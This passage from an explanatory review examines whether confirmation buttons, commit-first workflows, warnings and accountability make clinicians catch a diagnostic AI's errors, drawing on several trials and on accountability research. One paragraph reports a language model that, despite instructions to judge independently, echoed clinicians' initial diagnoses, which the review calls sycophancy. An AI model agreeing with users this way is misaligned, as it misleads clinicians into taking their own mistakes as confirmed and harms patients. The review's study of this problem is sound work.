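A confirmation step would therefore have very different effects for flagged and unflagged scans. Radiologists who check flagged scans will find many to reject, which could spare many healthy women further tests. But they would have to read about 1,700 unflagged scans to come across one cancer the AI missed, and they might miss it too, since the radiologists in this comparison failed to detect about 30% of cancers.

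Errors in diagnosis also take longer to discover. A destroyed aircraft is obvious immediately, but a missed cancer may not appear for a year or more, and even then doctors may disagree about whether anyone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of women in a Swiss programme who developed cancer between screenings, and judged that 31.1% of the cancers had potentially been missed. That share depends heavily on how the review is done, including whether the reviewers know that cancer appeared later.

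This delay makes a confirmation step less useful to clinicians, who need to find out which suggestions were wrong before they can learn which ones to doubt. It also makes the stored record more useful to the hospital, which can later compare clinicians' decisions with their patients' outcomes.

The settings also differ in who is harmed by an error. A student's error in the simulator harmed nobody. An airline pilot's error can kill the pilot, and a Patriot crew might die if they don't shoot or kill an ally if they do. In diagnosis, the patient suffers most of the harm. Concern for patients should give clinicians a stronger reason to check than students had, which favours a confirmation step.

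Cummings warns, however, that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" by distancing users from the people their decisions affect. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, far more people refused to give what they thought were electric shocks when they could see the victim. A radiologist who never meets the patient may feel some of this distance. But the airline accidents suggest that even people whose own lives are at stake can miss a machine's errors, so stronger motivation may not be enough.

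### When the AI is more accurate than the clinician

The most important difference is that a student who read the gauge could always be more accurate than the aid, whereas a clinician who studies a scan may still be less accurate than the AI. In the mammography comparison, the AI and the radiologists detected similar shares of cancers, but the AI cleared 93.0% of women without cancer, compared with 77.6% for the radiologists.

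Suppose a clinician and an AI each assess 1,000 scans, and every scan either shows a disease or doesn't. The AI is right in 900 cases, and the clinician working alone is right in 800. These hypothetical figures break down as follows:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 750 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 50 |

The clinician and the AI disagree about 200 scans, and the clinician is right about 50 of them. So when they disagree, the clinician has a 25% chance of being right.

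If the clinician always accepts the AI's answer, 900 decisions will be correct. If a confirmation step makes the clinician more sceptical, so that they stick to their own answer in a random half of the disagreements, they will correct 25 of the AI's errors but reject 75 of its right answers, leaving 850 correct decisions. The clinician will make 50 more mistakes, even though over-acceptance will fall from 100% to 75%, which looks like success.

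This result holds however the errors overlap. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, so the AI's overall lead of 100 correct answers equals the 150 disagreements in which it is right minus the 50 in which it is wrong. A clinician who is less accurate than the AI overall will therefore be right in fewer than half of their disagreements.

Overriding the AI helps when the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right in that kind of disagreement. If there are only two possible answers and both errors are equally harmful, the clinician must be right in more than 50% of such disagreements.

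The clinician can still improve on the AI by choosing when to override it. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 disagreements, the clinician has information the AI lacks, such as that an odd shadow is a surgical scar. If the clinician is right in 30 of those 40 cases and overrides the AI only in them, they will correct 30 errors and introduce 10. That makes 920 correct decisions, more than either would make alone. In the other 160 disagreements, the clinician is right only 20 times and should accept the AI's answer.

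The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a clinician to reject more wrong suggestions than right ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. The clinician who always sticks to their own answer rejects 50% of the wrong suggestions and about 17% of the right ones, which is only three times as likely. The one who overrides selectively rejects 30% and about 1%, which is 27 times as likely. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 49. In the flying task, by contrast, a student who read the gauges correctly could reject every wrong recommendation and no right ones.

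The 50% threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose missing a disease does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary test. If the AI finds nothing but the clinician suspects disease, ordering the test is worthwhile when the clinician has more than a 5% chance of being right. If the AI suspects disease but the clinician doesn't, the clinician needs more than a 95% chance of being right to justify dismissing the warning. A hospital could therefore let clinicians order extra tests freely but ask for good evidence before they dismiss an AI's warning.

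A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, shows how radiologists handle such disagreements. Radiologists and an AI assessed mammograms from nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists then discussed every case that a radiologist or the AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that when only one radiologist had flagged a mammogram, the group recalled 14.2% of the women for more tests, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, the group recalled 4.6%, but 22% of those recalled had cancer.

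Radiologists seem to have wanted much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's warning than on a colleague's. These figures don't show whether the radiologists were wrong to dismiss so many of its warnings. They may have picked out the few that were obviously serious, and nearly all the others may have been false alarms. Finding out would require knowing how many of the women they did not recall later developed cancer, which the researchers planned to examine after a follow-up period.

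In a knee study described by BrainFacts, 40 clinicians' accuracy in finding ligament tears on MRI scans rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Preventing all of those mistakes would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points, compared with the gain of about nine points from AI. A confirmation step that prevented them all would still do more harm than good if it made clinicians lose more than about a fifth of the AI's benefit.

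An AI that has beaten doctors in a trial may do worse on a hospital's own scanners or patients, so clinicians should not defer to it on the trial result alone. In the example, if the AI's accuracy fell to 70% while the clinician's stayed at 80%, the clinician would be right in most of their disagreements, and checking would become valuable again. A hospital can find out who is right more often when the two disagree by using a commit-first workflow for a sample of cases and following up the disagreements.

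## Which confirmation steps have been tested in diagnosis, and what did they do?

Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares the same diagnostic software with and without a simple accept button, so the evidence on how clicking one affects clinicians is indirect. Designs that require more effort have had mixed results. A warning that varied from case to case improved physicians' scores. Members of the public were better at resisting wrong advice from an AI when they had to ask for the advice, wait for it or give their own answer before seeing it. Among clinicians, answering first has not shown a clear benefit.

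### The missing trial of a click

Some studies include an accept button only to record decisions. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, had 68 health professionals, most of them nurses, accept or reject AI recommendations in 21 short cases. The participants' choices showed how much they relied on the AI, but not whether having to choose had any effect.

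Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies for their review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They highlight the influence of clinicians' experience, clinicians' attitudes to AI and the use of explanations, but not confirmation steps. The closest to a direct comparison is a simulation by Cenacchi and colleagues, which involved no clinicians.

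A real trial would have to specify how findings enter the report without the click, because the same button could raise acceptance at one hospital and lower it at another. If the software otherwise puts the AI's findings straight into the report, adding a click should lower acceptance, because a finding now stays out unless the radiologist acts. If radiologists otherwise type every finding themselves, the button makes agreeing much quicker, and acceptance will probably rise.

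### How a click could raise acceptance

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs with an AI's help and recorded whether each of 33 findings was present. "No" was preselected for every finding. Only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who changed no answers would have been right 93% of the time but missed every abnormality. The participants were right about 90% of the time and found most of the abnormalities.

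This default favoured the AI when it found nothing and worked against it when it flagged something. Software that preselected "accept" would favour the AI every time. All the radiologists had the same default, so we can't tell from the experiment how much difference the default made.

Effort also matters, because rejecting a diagnosis usually takes longer than accepting it. The clinician has to supply a different one, and some software also requires a reason. If a rejection takes 20 seconds longer and a radiologist doubts 30 suggestions in a shift, rejecting them all adds ten minutes. Cenacchi and colleagues' interface has a third button that defers the decision. This gives an unsure clinician an alternative to accepting, but somebody still has to decide the case later.

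A confirmation screen may also persuade clinicians simply by repeating the AI's suggestion. The veterinary experiment offers some indirect evidence. Its display gave the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw this display from the start identified 48% of findings when the AI's confidence was 60% to 65%, but only 20% when it was 55% to 59%. The triangle added little information to the percentage beside it, yet it seems to have had a large effect. Part of the jump may have been reasonable, since the triangle also showed that the AI's developers counted the finding as present. A dialogue box that restates the diagnosis and asks the clinician to confirm it would add even less information.

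Finally, clicking to confirm a result may make clinicians feel that they have checked it. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital and watched three of them work. The ophthalmologists were screening diabetic patients with an AI that checks for two signs of retinal damage and labels each image green, yellow or red. When every image was green, they spent about 5 seconds on each instead of about 15. One said the green labels gave her "a feeling of security". But the AI doesn't check for tumours, and another ophthalmologist recalled a large one in an image labelled green.

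In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians' confidence rose significantly when they explored patients' data with an AI tool, but their accuracy did not. One chief physician described using the tool to confirm her own line of thought. The study involved only about 16 clinicians, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

Taking part in a process may also make people trust its result. Bach and colleagues cite a fantasy baseball experiment in which players who believed they had customised the software's advice followed it more often, whether or not the advice was accurate. Clicking "confirm" is a much smaller contribution than customising a system, so its effect is probably smaller.

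None of these influences gives the clinician new information about the patient, so they could easily increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice. A click might also reduce acceptance by making some clinicians pause. Only a trial with known errors in the advice could show which effect is larger.

### A warning that varies with the case

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display meant to help physicians recognize when to doubt ChatGPT's recommendations. The trial was similar to Qazi's earlier one, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and serious errors planted in three of the six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and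 an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models.

Physicians with the extra display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases.

The display required no action, so it was a reminder rather than a confirmation step. But unlike the word "Verify" in Skitka's simulator, it could show physicians which recommendations to doubt. Physicians in the treatment group received both the test result and the traffic light, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

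We also can't tell whether the lights made physicians check more. A physician could have just followed the lights, accepting green recommendations and rejecting red ones without studying the case more closely. That would still improve the diagnoses, but the physician would be relying on three other AIs instead of the original one.

The lights may work less well on errors that models make themselves. The researchers wrote the errors used in the test, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. But language models learn from similar text, so when one makes a mistake, others may make it too, and the light would then be green for a wrong recommendation.

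### Comparing a scan with known examples

A more demanding design gives clinicians something to check the AI's diagnosis against. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays on which doctors had confirmed the same disease. Physicians were meant to compare the images before accepting the diagnosis.

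Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays: three with the reference images, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the option of highlighting the areas that had influenced the AI, and three without AI. The AI correctly diagnosed two thirds of the X-rays.

| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with reference images | 69% | 27% |
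| Diagnosis with highlighted areas | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| No AI | 45% | 24% |

The reference images made no difference when the AI was wrong, which is when a verification step needs to work. When the AI was right, accuracy was five points higher with the images than with the diagnosis alone, but each average has a standard error of six points.

Counting both correct and incorrect advice, physicians were right about 55% of the time with the reference images, 52% with the diagnosis alone and 38% without AI. The paper gives 70% as the overall accuracy with the images, but that figure covers only correct advice.

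The AI's errors may have done little harm for the images to prevent. Physicians without AI did no better on the X-rays that the AI got wrong, so these were probably hard cases. The images also showed only the disease that the AI had suggested. If the AI wrongly suggested an enlarged heart, the physician saw four images of enlarged hearts and no examples of the correct diagnosis. Adding examples of the most likely alternatives would make the comparison fairer.

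Solomon and colleagues see particular promise in the reference images for physicians who are unsure. Among diagnoses given with low confidence, about 30% were right when physicians saw the images, compared with about 15% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the images, so the images may have changed which diagnoses were rated low-confidence. The two percentages may therefore describe quite different sets of cases.

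Checking also has to be easy enough to be worth doing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An experienced radiologist already knows what an enlarged heart looks like, so comparing five X-rays may not take less effort than making the diagnosis alone.

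### Asking, waiting and answering first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing, which came from medical training, to AI advice. They tested it on 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both the ingredient and the substitute, and it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

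Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer, depending on the design. The rest had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
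| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-acceptance from 64% to 48%, but people with forcing still did far worse on those meals than people without AI. For the complete decision, which included the substitute, over-acceptance was 30% without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

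Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals, and the reason seems to be that it made people more sceptical of right advice as well as wrong advice. The AI was right on 75% of the meals. On those meals, the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the advice appeared at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. Wrong advice was less common, so this loss nearly cancelled out the gain on meals where the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test the loss directly, and it may be partly chance.

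The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. In one of them, people only had to click to see the advice, which gave them a reason to look at the meal first. An accept button doesn't give them that reason, because they click it after the advice has appeared.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. People who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, though, participants rated their wish to use the system frequently almost as high with forcing (3.62 on a five-point scale) as without it (3.78), and the difference could be chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

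Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in fields such as healthcare may tolerate this friction better than consumers do. That seems plausible, but a doctor faces it dozens of times a day, while the participants in this experiment finished in about 15 minutes.

Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others. When the AI was wrong, they made the complete decision correctly 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, which makes the difference between them less clear.

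Later results have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for shortest paths through networks or corrected short texts. Showing them part of the AI's explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced over-reliance compared with showing none, but showing the whole explanation worked better. For these tasks, making checking easier seems to have helped more than making people work harder.

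Some tests aimed at clinicians are still at an early stage. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment on forcing when the clinician and the AI disagree. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza) describes an ongoing study that gives clinicians and medical students two competing diagnoses, each with an argument for it, instead of one recommendation. A clinician can't simply accept this advice, because accepting one diagnosis means rejecting the other.

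### Writing a reason and considering the opposite

Bach and colleagues built a prototype that combined several steps and showed it to six ophthalmologists. The doctor looked at the images and entered an assessment before seeing the AI's labels. If the doctor had found something abnormal, the software displayed a box for a written justification. If only the AI had found something abnormal, the software displayed the AI's marks and prompted the doctor to look again.

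Three of the six could not imagine these steps making them more accurate. The other three expected better diagnoses but slower work. One said that with unlimited time, "this would be the optimal way to do it". Another rejected the written justification as a waste of time, partly because doctors already describe abnormal findings in the patient's record. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so either group could be right.

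Patients wait at the hospital for their results, and a doctor has an hour to finish each screening after receiving the images. Spending 5 seconds instead of 15 on each of a patient's ten images saves 100 seconds, so hiding the labels until the doctor has read every image would add about an hour of reading for every 36 patients with only green labels.

However, the doctor would have spent those seconds checking. Any step that makes doctors look properly at green images will take time, because it removes a shortcut. The hospital has to decide whether the AI is accurate enough for the shortcut to be safe, and it can't determine that by asking doctors whether they are busy.

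Four of the six thought the invitation to take a second look would be the most helpful for catching details they had missed. It also adds little work, because it appears only when the AI has found something that the doctor hasn't. But it doesn't help when both miss a problem. The prototype then displays a banner saying that the AI found nothing, which may make the doctor more confident in the mistake.

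The written justification also made reporting a normal eye the quickest way to finish, since only abnormal findings required one.

### Reading the case before seeing the AI's answer

The veterinary experiment tested the commit-first workflow. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together, which Fogliato and colleagues call one-step reading. The other eight recorded their findings before seeing the AI's output and could then revise them, which is two-step reading.

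Radiologists who read the case before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the advice from the start. They identified 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71%. The effects of right and wrong advice are best compared on findings where radiologists normally agree, because the true answer is clearest there. On these findings, radiologists who read first accepted 34% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 38% for the others, and rejected 6% of its right answers, compared with 4%.

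Both of these last two differences could be due to chance. If both are real, reading first caused more errors than it prevented. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so 1,000 findings would include about 60 wrong answers and 940 right ones. Reading first would then prevent about two wrong acceptances and add about 19 wrong rejections.

The two-step readers hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They also rated the AI less useful. Recording an answer may have made them reluctant to reconsider it, in which case the workflow led them to rely on their own first impression instead of the AI.

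Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether clinicians should see a language model's analysis before or after giving their own answers. They found that the order mattered less than having the AI at all. Seventy American clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, and then revised their answers. In both groups, the software could also compare the clinician's reasoning with the AI's and criticise each.

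Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered without it first scored 75% on those answers and 82% after seeing it, though some of that improvement may have come from looking at the case again. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. This counts against commit-first workflows, but only where the AI's advice is good. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored 87% in the main analysis. Clinicians who deferred to it more would usually have done better, so the trial can't show which order protects patients when the AI is wrong. When clinicians saw the AI second, their scores for actionable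 decisions fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

The groups differed in more than the order. Clinicians who went first automatically saw a comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, while this was optional for the AI-first group. A third of the clinicians who went first never discussed the case with the AI beyond the required input, compared with 11% of the AI-first group.

Another problem was that the AI copied the clinicians. It had instructions to analyse each case independently, but it had already received the clinician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Language models often agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

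A clinician who has made a mistake may see the AI repeat it and take that as confirmation, which undermines the purpose of a second opinion. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), members of the public diagnosed medical cases and then received an AI's opinion. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they changed it in only 4 of 324 trials. To prevent this problem, the software should run the AI on the case alone and store the result before it receives the clinician's answer. An image classifier that never receives the radiologist's report doesn't have this problem.

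*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a commit-first workflow against wrong advice. In the study, 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

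Answering first did not help. In the last ten recordings, where every AI suggestion was wrong, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's suggestion first were right 65% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so the over-acceptance rates were 48% and 35%. The difference of about 12 points is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it doesn't suggest a large benefit either.

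The participants' unaided accuracy stayed fairly steady throughout, but once the AI's accuracy had fallen, their final answers were worse than their first ones because they changed correct answers to wrong ones. Only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves instead of the AI because its advertised accuracy was so high.

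In the last block, the AI was wrong ten times in a row, which is an extreme case, and the researchers had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. Participants had no patient to examine and no other information. A doctor with a stethoscope and a medical history would have more evidence to check the AI's answer against.

Clinicians who record their own diagnosis first can also make good use of the AI's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and residents recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The two differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and the clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these, far more than the 5% that the veterinary radiologists revised. Switching made their diagnosis correct in 379 cases. When their first diagnosis was right and the AI's was different, they abandoned their own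 about 30% of the time. All the clinicians answered first, so the study can't show whether they would have accepted more wrong advice if they had seen the AI's diagnosis before making their own.

These results suggest that recording an answer has no consistent effect on what clinicians do next. Veterinary radiologists with a median of nine years' experience mostly kept their answers, while groups that included many residents and students changed theirs much more often. Clinicians' confidence in their first reading may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and AI systems also differed.

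It is unclear whether answering first slows doctors down as much as the ophthalmologists feared. Veterinary radiologists spent an average of 191 seconds per image when they read first and 189 seconds when they didn't, but their speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Among participants who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. Neither experiment resembles eye screening, where most patients have nothing wrong and doctors save time by hurrying through the images that the AI has labelled green.

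## When does accountability make clinicians check, and when does it make them defer?

Accountability can make people think harder about a decision, but it can also make them defend a choice they have already made or tell their audience what it seems to want to hear. Psychologists know fairly well which conditions produce which response, and most confirmation steps don't meet the conditions for harder thinking. In one experiment, telling physicians that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis had no detectable effect on their accuracy. In another, radiologists followed slightly more of an AI's false alarms when they believed its results would stay in the patient's record.

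### Lerner and Tetlock's conditions

The most influential account is Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), which reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, know the subject reasonably well, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in how it turned out.

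Few arrangements meet all these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock said in an interview that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement (Beck, 2017, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*).

People who are held accountable look for the easiest way to reach a defensible position. If they know what their audience thinks, they can adopt that view. If they have already committed themselves, they can look for reasons why they were right. When neither is possible, they have to imagine what a critic might say, which means considering the evidence on both sides.

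Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, had already tested this explanation. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some participants gave their opinions confidentially. Others expected to justify them in a taped discussion with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and half afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, giving higher scores to people who recognised several considerations and related them to each other.

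| Expected to justify their views to | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion given first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability to a stranger with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and less complex if they did so afterwards. People who knew the stranger's politics shifted their opinions towards the stranger's. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, those who wrote their thoughts first averaged 4.80 when they were not accountable, 5.49 when they expected to meet a liberal and 4.37 when they expected to meet a conservative.

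The increase in complexity was only half a point on a seven-point scale. Unlike a diagnosis, an opinion on capital punishment also can't be checked against a correct answer, so the experiment can't show that complex thinking made anyone more accurate.

Timing is also a problem, because even the participants who gave their opinions first already knew they would have to justify them. They may have considered both sides, chosen one, and then written only the reasons that supported it. If clinicians do the same, a hospital can infer very little from a one-sided note in a patient's record about how carefully they thought before writing it.

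### More thought and better judgement

Thinking harder doesn't always improve judgment. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had 160 undergraduates predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. Some also received irrelevant details, such as how often he played tennis, and these made their predictions less extreme. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions. These people also responded more to additional useful information. They used more of the information they had but were no better at judging which parts mattered.

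A radiologist who would have dismissed a wrong AI suggestion as doubtful might give it more weight if they expected someone to ask whether they had considered it.

Most of this evidence comes from students, but *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports an experiment with professional regulators, who judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. When they were accountable, they took longer, recalled the facts better and avoided giving too much weight to what they had read last. This is more encouraging than the study of pilots in which accountability had no significant effect, but the regulators had no automated aid to defer to.

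The wider literature is mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments and finds that accountability has many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither process accountability nor outcome accountability significantly changed people's moral judgements. According to the regulators' study, the most common effect in earlier experiments was that people took longer to decide. Better judgement may require more time, but a clinician can take longer and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

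The preference for process accountability is less well supported than the other conditions. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory studies did not tell people which procedures their evaluators considered good, so people had to choose a method they could defend to almost anyone. In an organisation with established procedures, staff know what is expected and may simply conform. If a hospital requires radiologists to open the previous scan before accepting an AI finding, a busy radiologist can open it without studying it.

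The effect of accountability may also depend on the type of task. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required people to take in a pattern as a whole. Reading a scan is arguably closer to the second kind. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month forecasting tournament in which outcome accountability produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability, and the gap grew over time.

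Radiologists get much slower feedback than forecasters, who can compare their predictions with events as they happen. Outcome accountability would therefore probably teach radiologists less. It seems reasonable for hospitals to ask clinicians how they reached their decisions and also tell them how their cases turned out.

Even the right kind of accountability may only change which mistakes people make. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make this point about intelligence analysts. If their superiors blame them only for missed threats, analysts will raise more alarms, including more false ones. Their performance improves only if they get better at telling threats from harmless events.

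The same is true of AI suggestions. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, clinicians rejected 60 of the 100 wrong suggestions and 135 of the 900 right ones, and made 825 correct decisions. Suppose accountability leads them to reject 80 of the wrong suggestions. There are two ways this could happen:

- **They become more suspicious of everything.** If they are no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, the standard model of signal detection implies that they will also reject about 294 right suggestions. They will then make only about 686 correct decisions.
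- **They check more carefully.** If they still reject only 135 right suggestions, they will make 845 correct decisions.

Over-acceptance falls from 40% to 20% in both cases, so only under-acceptance shows which of the two has happened.

### Testing the confirmation steps

Clicking to accept an AI's answer usually meets none of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The clinician has already seen the answer and has little reason to expect questions, and the click doesn't record how they decided. If the hospital reviews these decisions, it may well concentrate on cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI, and clinicians will soon learn that they can avoid questions by agreeing.

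Who sees the clicks also matters. In the IHE proposal, radiologists' verdicts on the AI can go to the vendor. Beck quotes a warning from Tetlock's work that people may assert their own views more strongly, or disengage from the task, when they think an audience has no legitimate right to influence them. A radiologist could easily feel this way about the vendor.

A reminder to verify has no audience at all, so it isn't a form of accountability.

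Requiring a written reason comes closer to the kind of accountability that makes clinicians check, because they have to explain how they reached the decision. But they usually write it after making up their minds, when people tend to defend themselves. It would be better if they knew before opening the scan that they would have to explain their reading, whether or not they agreed with the AI. If they have to give a reason only when they override the AI, they can infer that the hospital prefers them to agree with it.

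The commit-first workflow prevents clinicians from adopting the AI's view in their first diagnosis, because they don't yet know what it is. This resembles the condition that the audience's views should be unknown, although clinicians don't have to explain themselves to the AI. But once they have recorded a diagnosis, they may defend it against correct advice, especially if they expect someone to compare their first and final answers. A hospital could reduce this pressure by treating the first answer as a private draft. The experiments on commit-first workflows had mixed results, and they did not vary whether anyone would question the clinician's first answer, so they don't show how much this pressure matters.

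A signature meets more of the conditions than a click does. Radiologists know before they start that they will sign the report, and that doctors who care about accuracy will read it. But most questions about a signed report come after something has gone wrong, so signing mainly creates outcome accountability. Radiologists also signed their reports before they used AI, so the signature adds no new reason to check the AI's findings.

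A hospital could meet more of the conditions by telling radiologists before a shift that a senior colleague will pick a few of their cases at random and ask how they reached each diagnosis. The colleague would include cases where the radiologist agreed with the AI, and would not say beforehand what they think of the AI.

Such reviews would rarely uncover an AI error. If 2% of suggestions are wrong and the colleague reviews one case in 100, they will see, on average, one wrong suggestion in every 5,000 cases. The conversation would therefore have to focus on how the radiologist examined the scan. It would also be hard to keep the radiologist from knowing the colleague's views, because radiologists in the same department may work together for 20 years, whereas participants in the 1989 experiment expected to talk to a stranger.

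### Telling people that they are responsible

The evidence is poor for the simpler approach of telling clinicians that the decision is theirs. Telling people this did not help in the hiring study that BrainFacts describes, which appears to be *Check the box!* by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023). In the same study, warning people that the AI system could make errors did lead them to check the applicants' information more thoroughly.

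In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liu and Wu tested how physicians respond to statements about responsibility. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from questions in China's medical licensing exam. All of them used a commit-first workflow, entering their own diagnosis before seeing ChatGPT's. If the two diagnoses differed, the software asked whether they wanted to revise their answer. Otherwise, they went on to the next case.

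The analysis included 96 physicians in four groups of 24. The control group received no special statement about responsibility. The second group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and the third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. The fourth group saw a prompt about responsibility when the physician and ChatGPT disagreed, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility.

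| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Prompt on disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

The statement that physicians were fully responsible made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of nearly ten points in either direction. The result fits Lerner and Tetlock's account well, because the physicians read that they were responsible but had no reason to expect to discuss their diagnoses with anyone.

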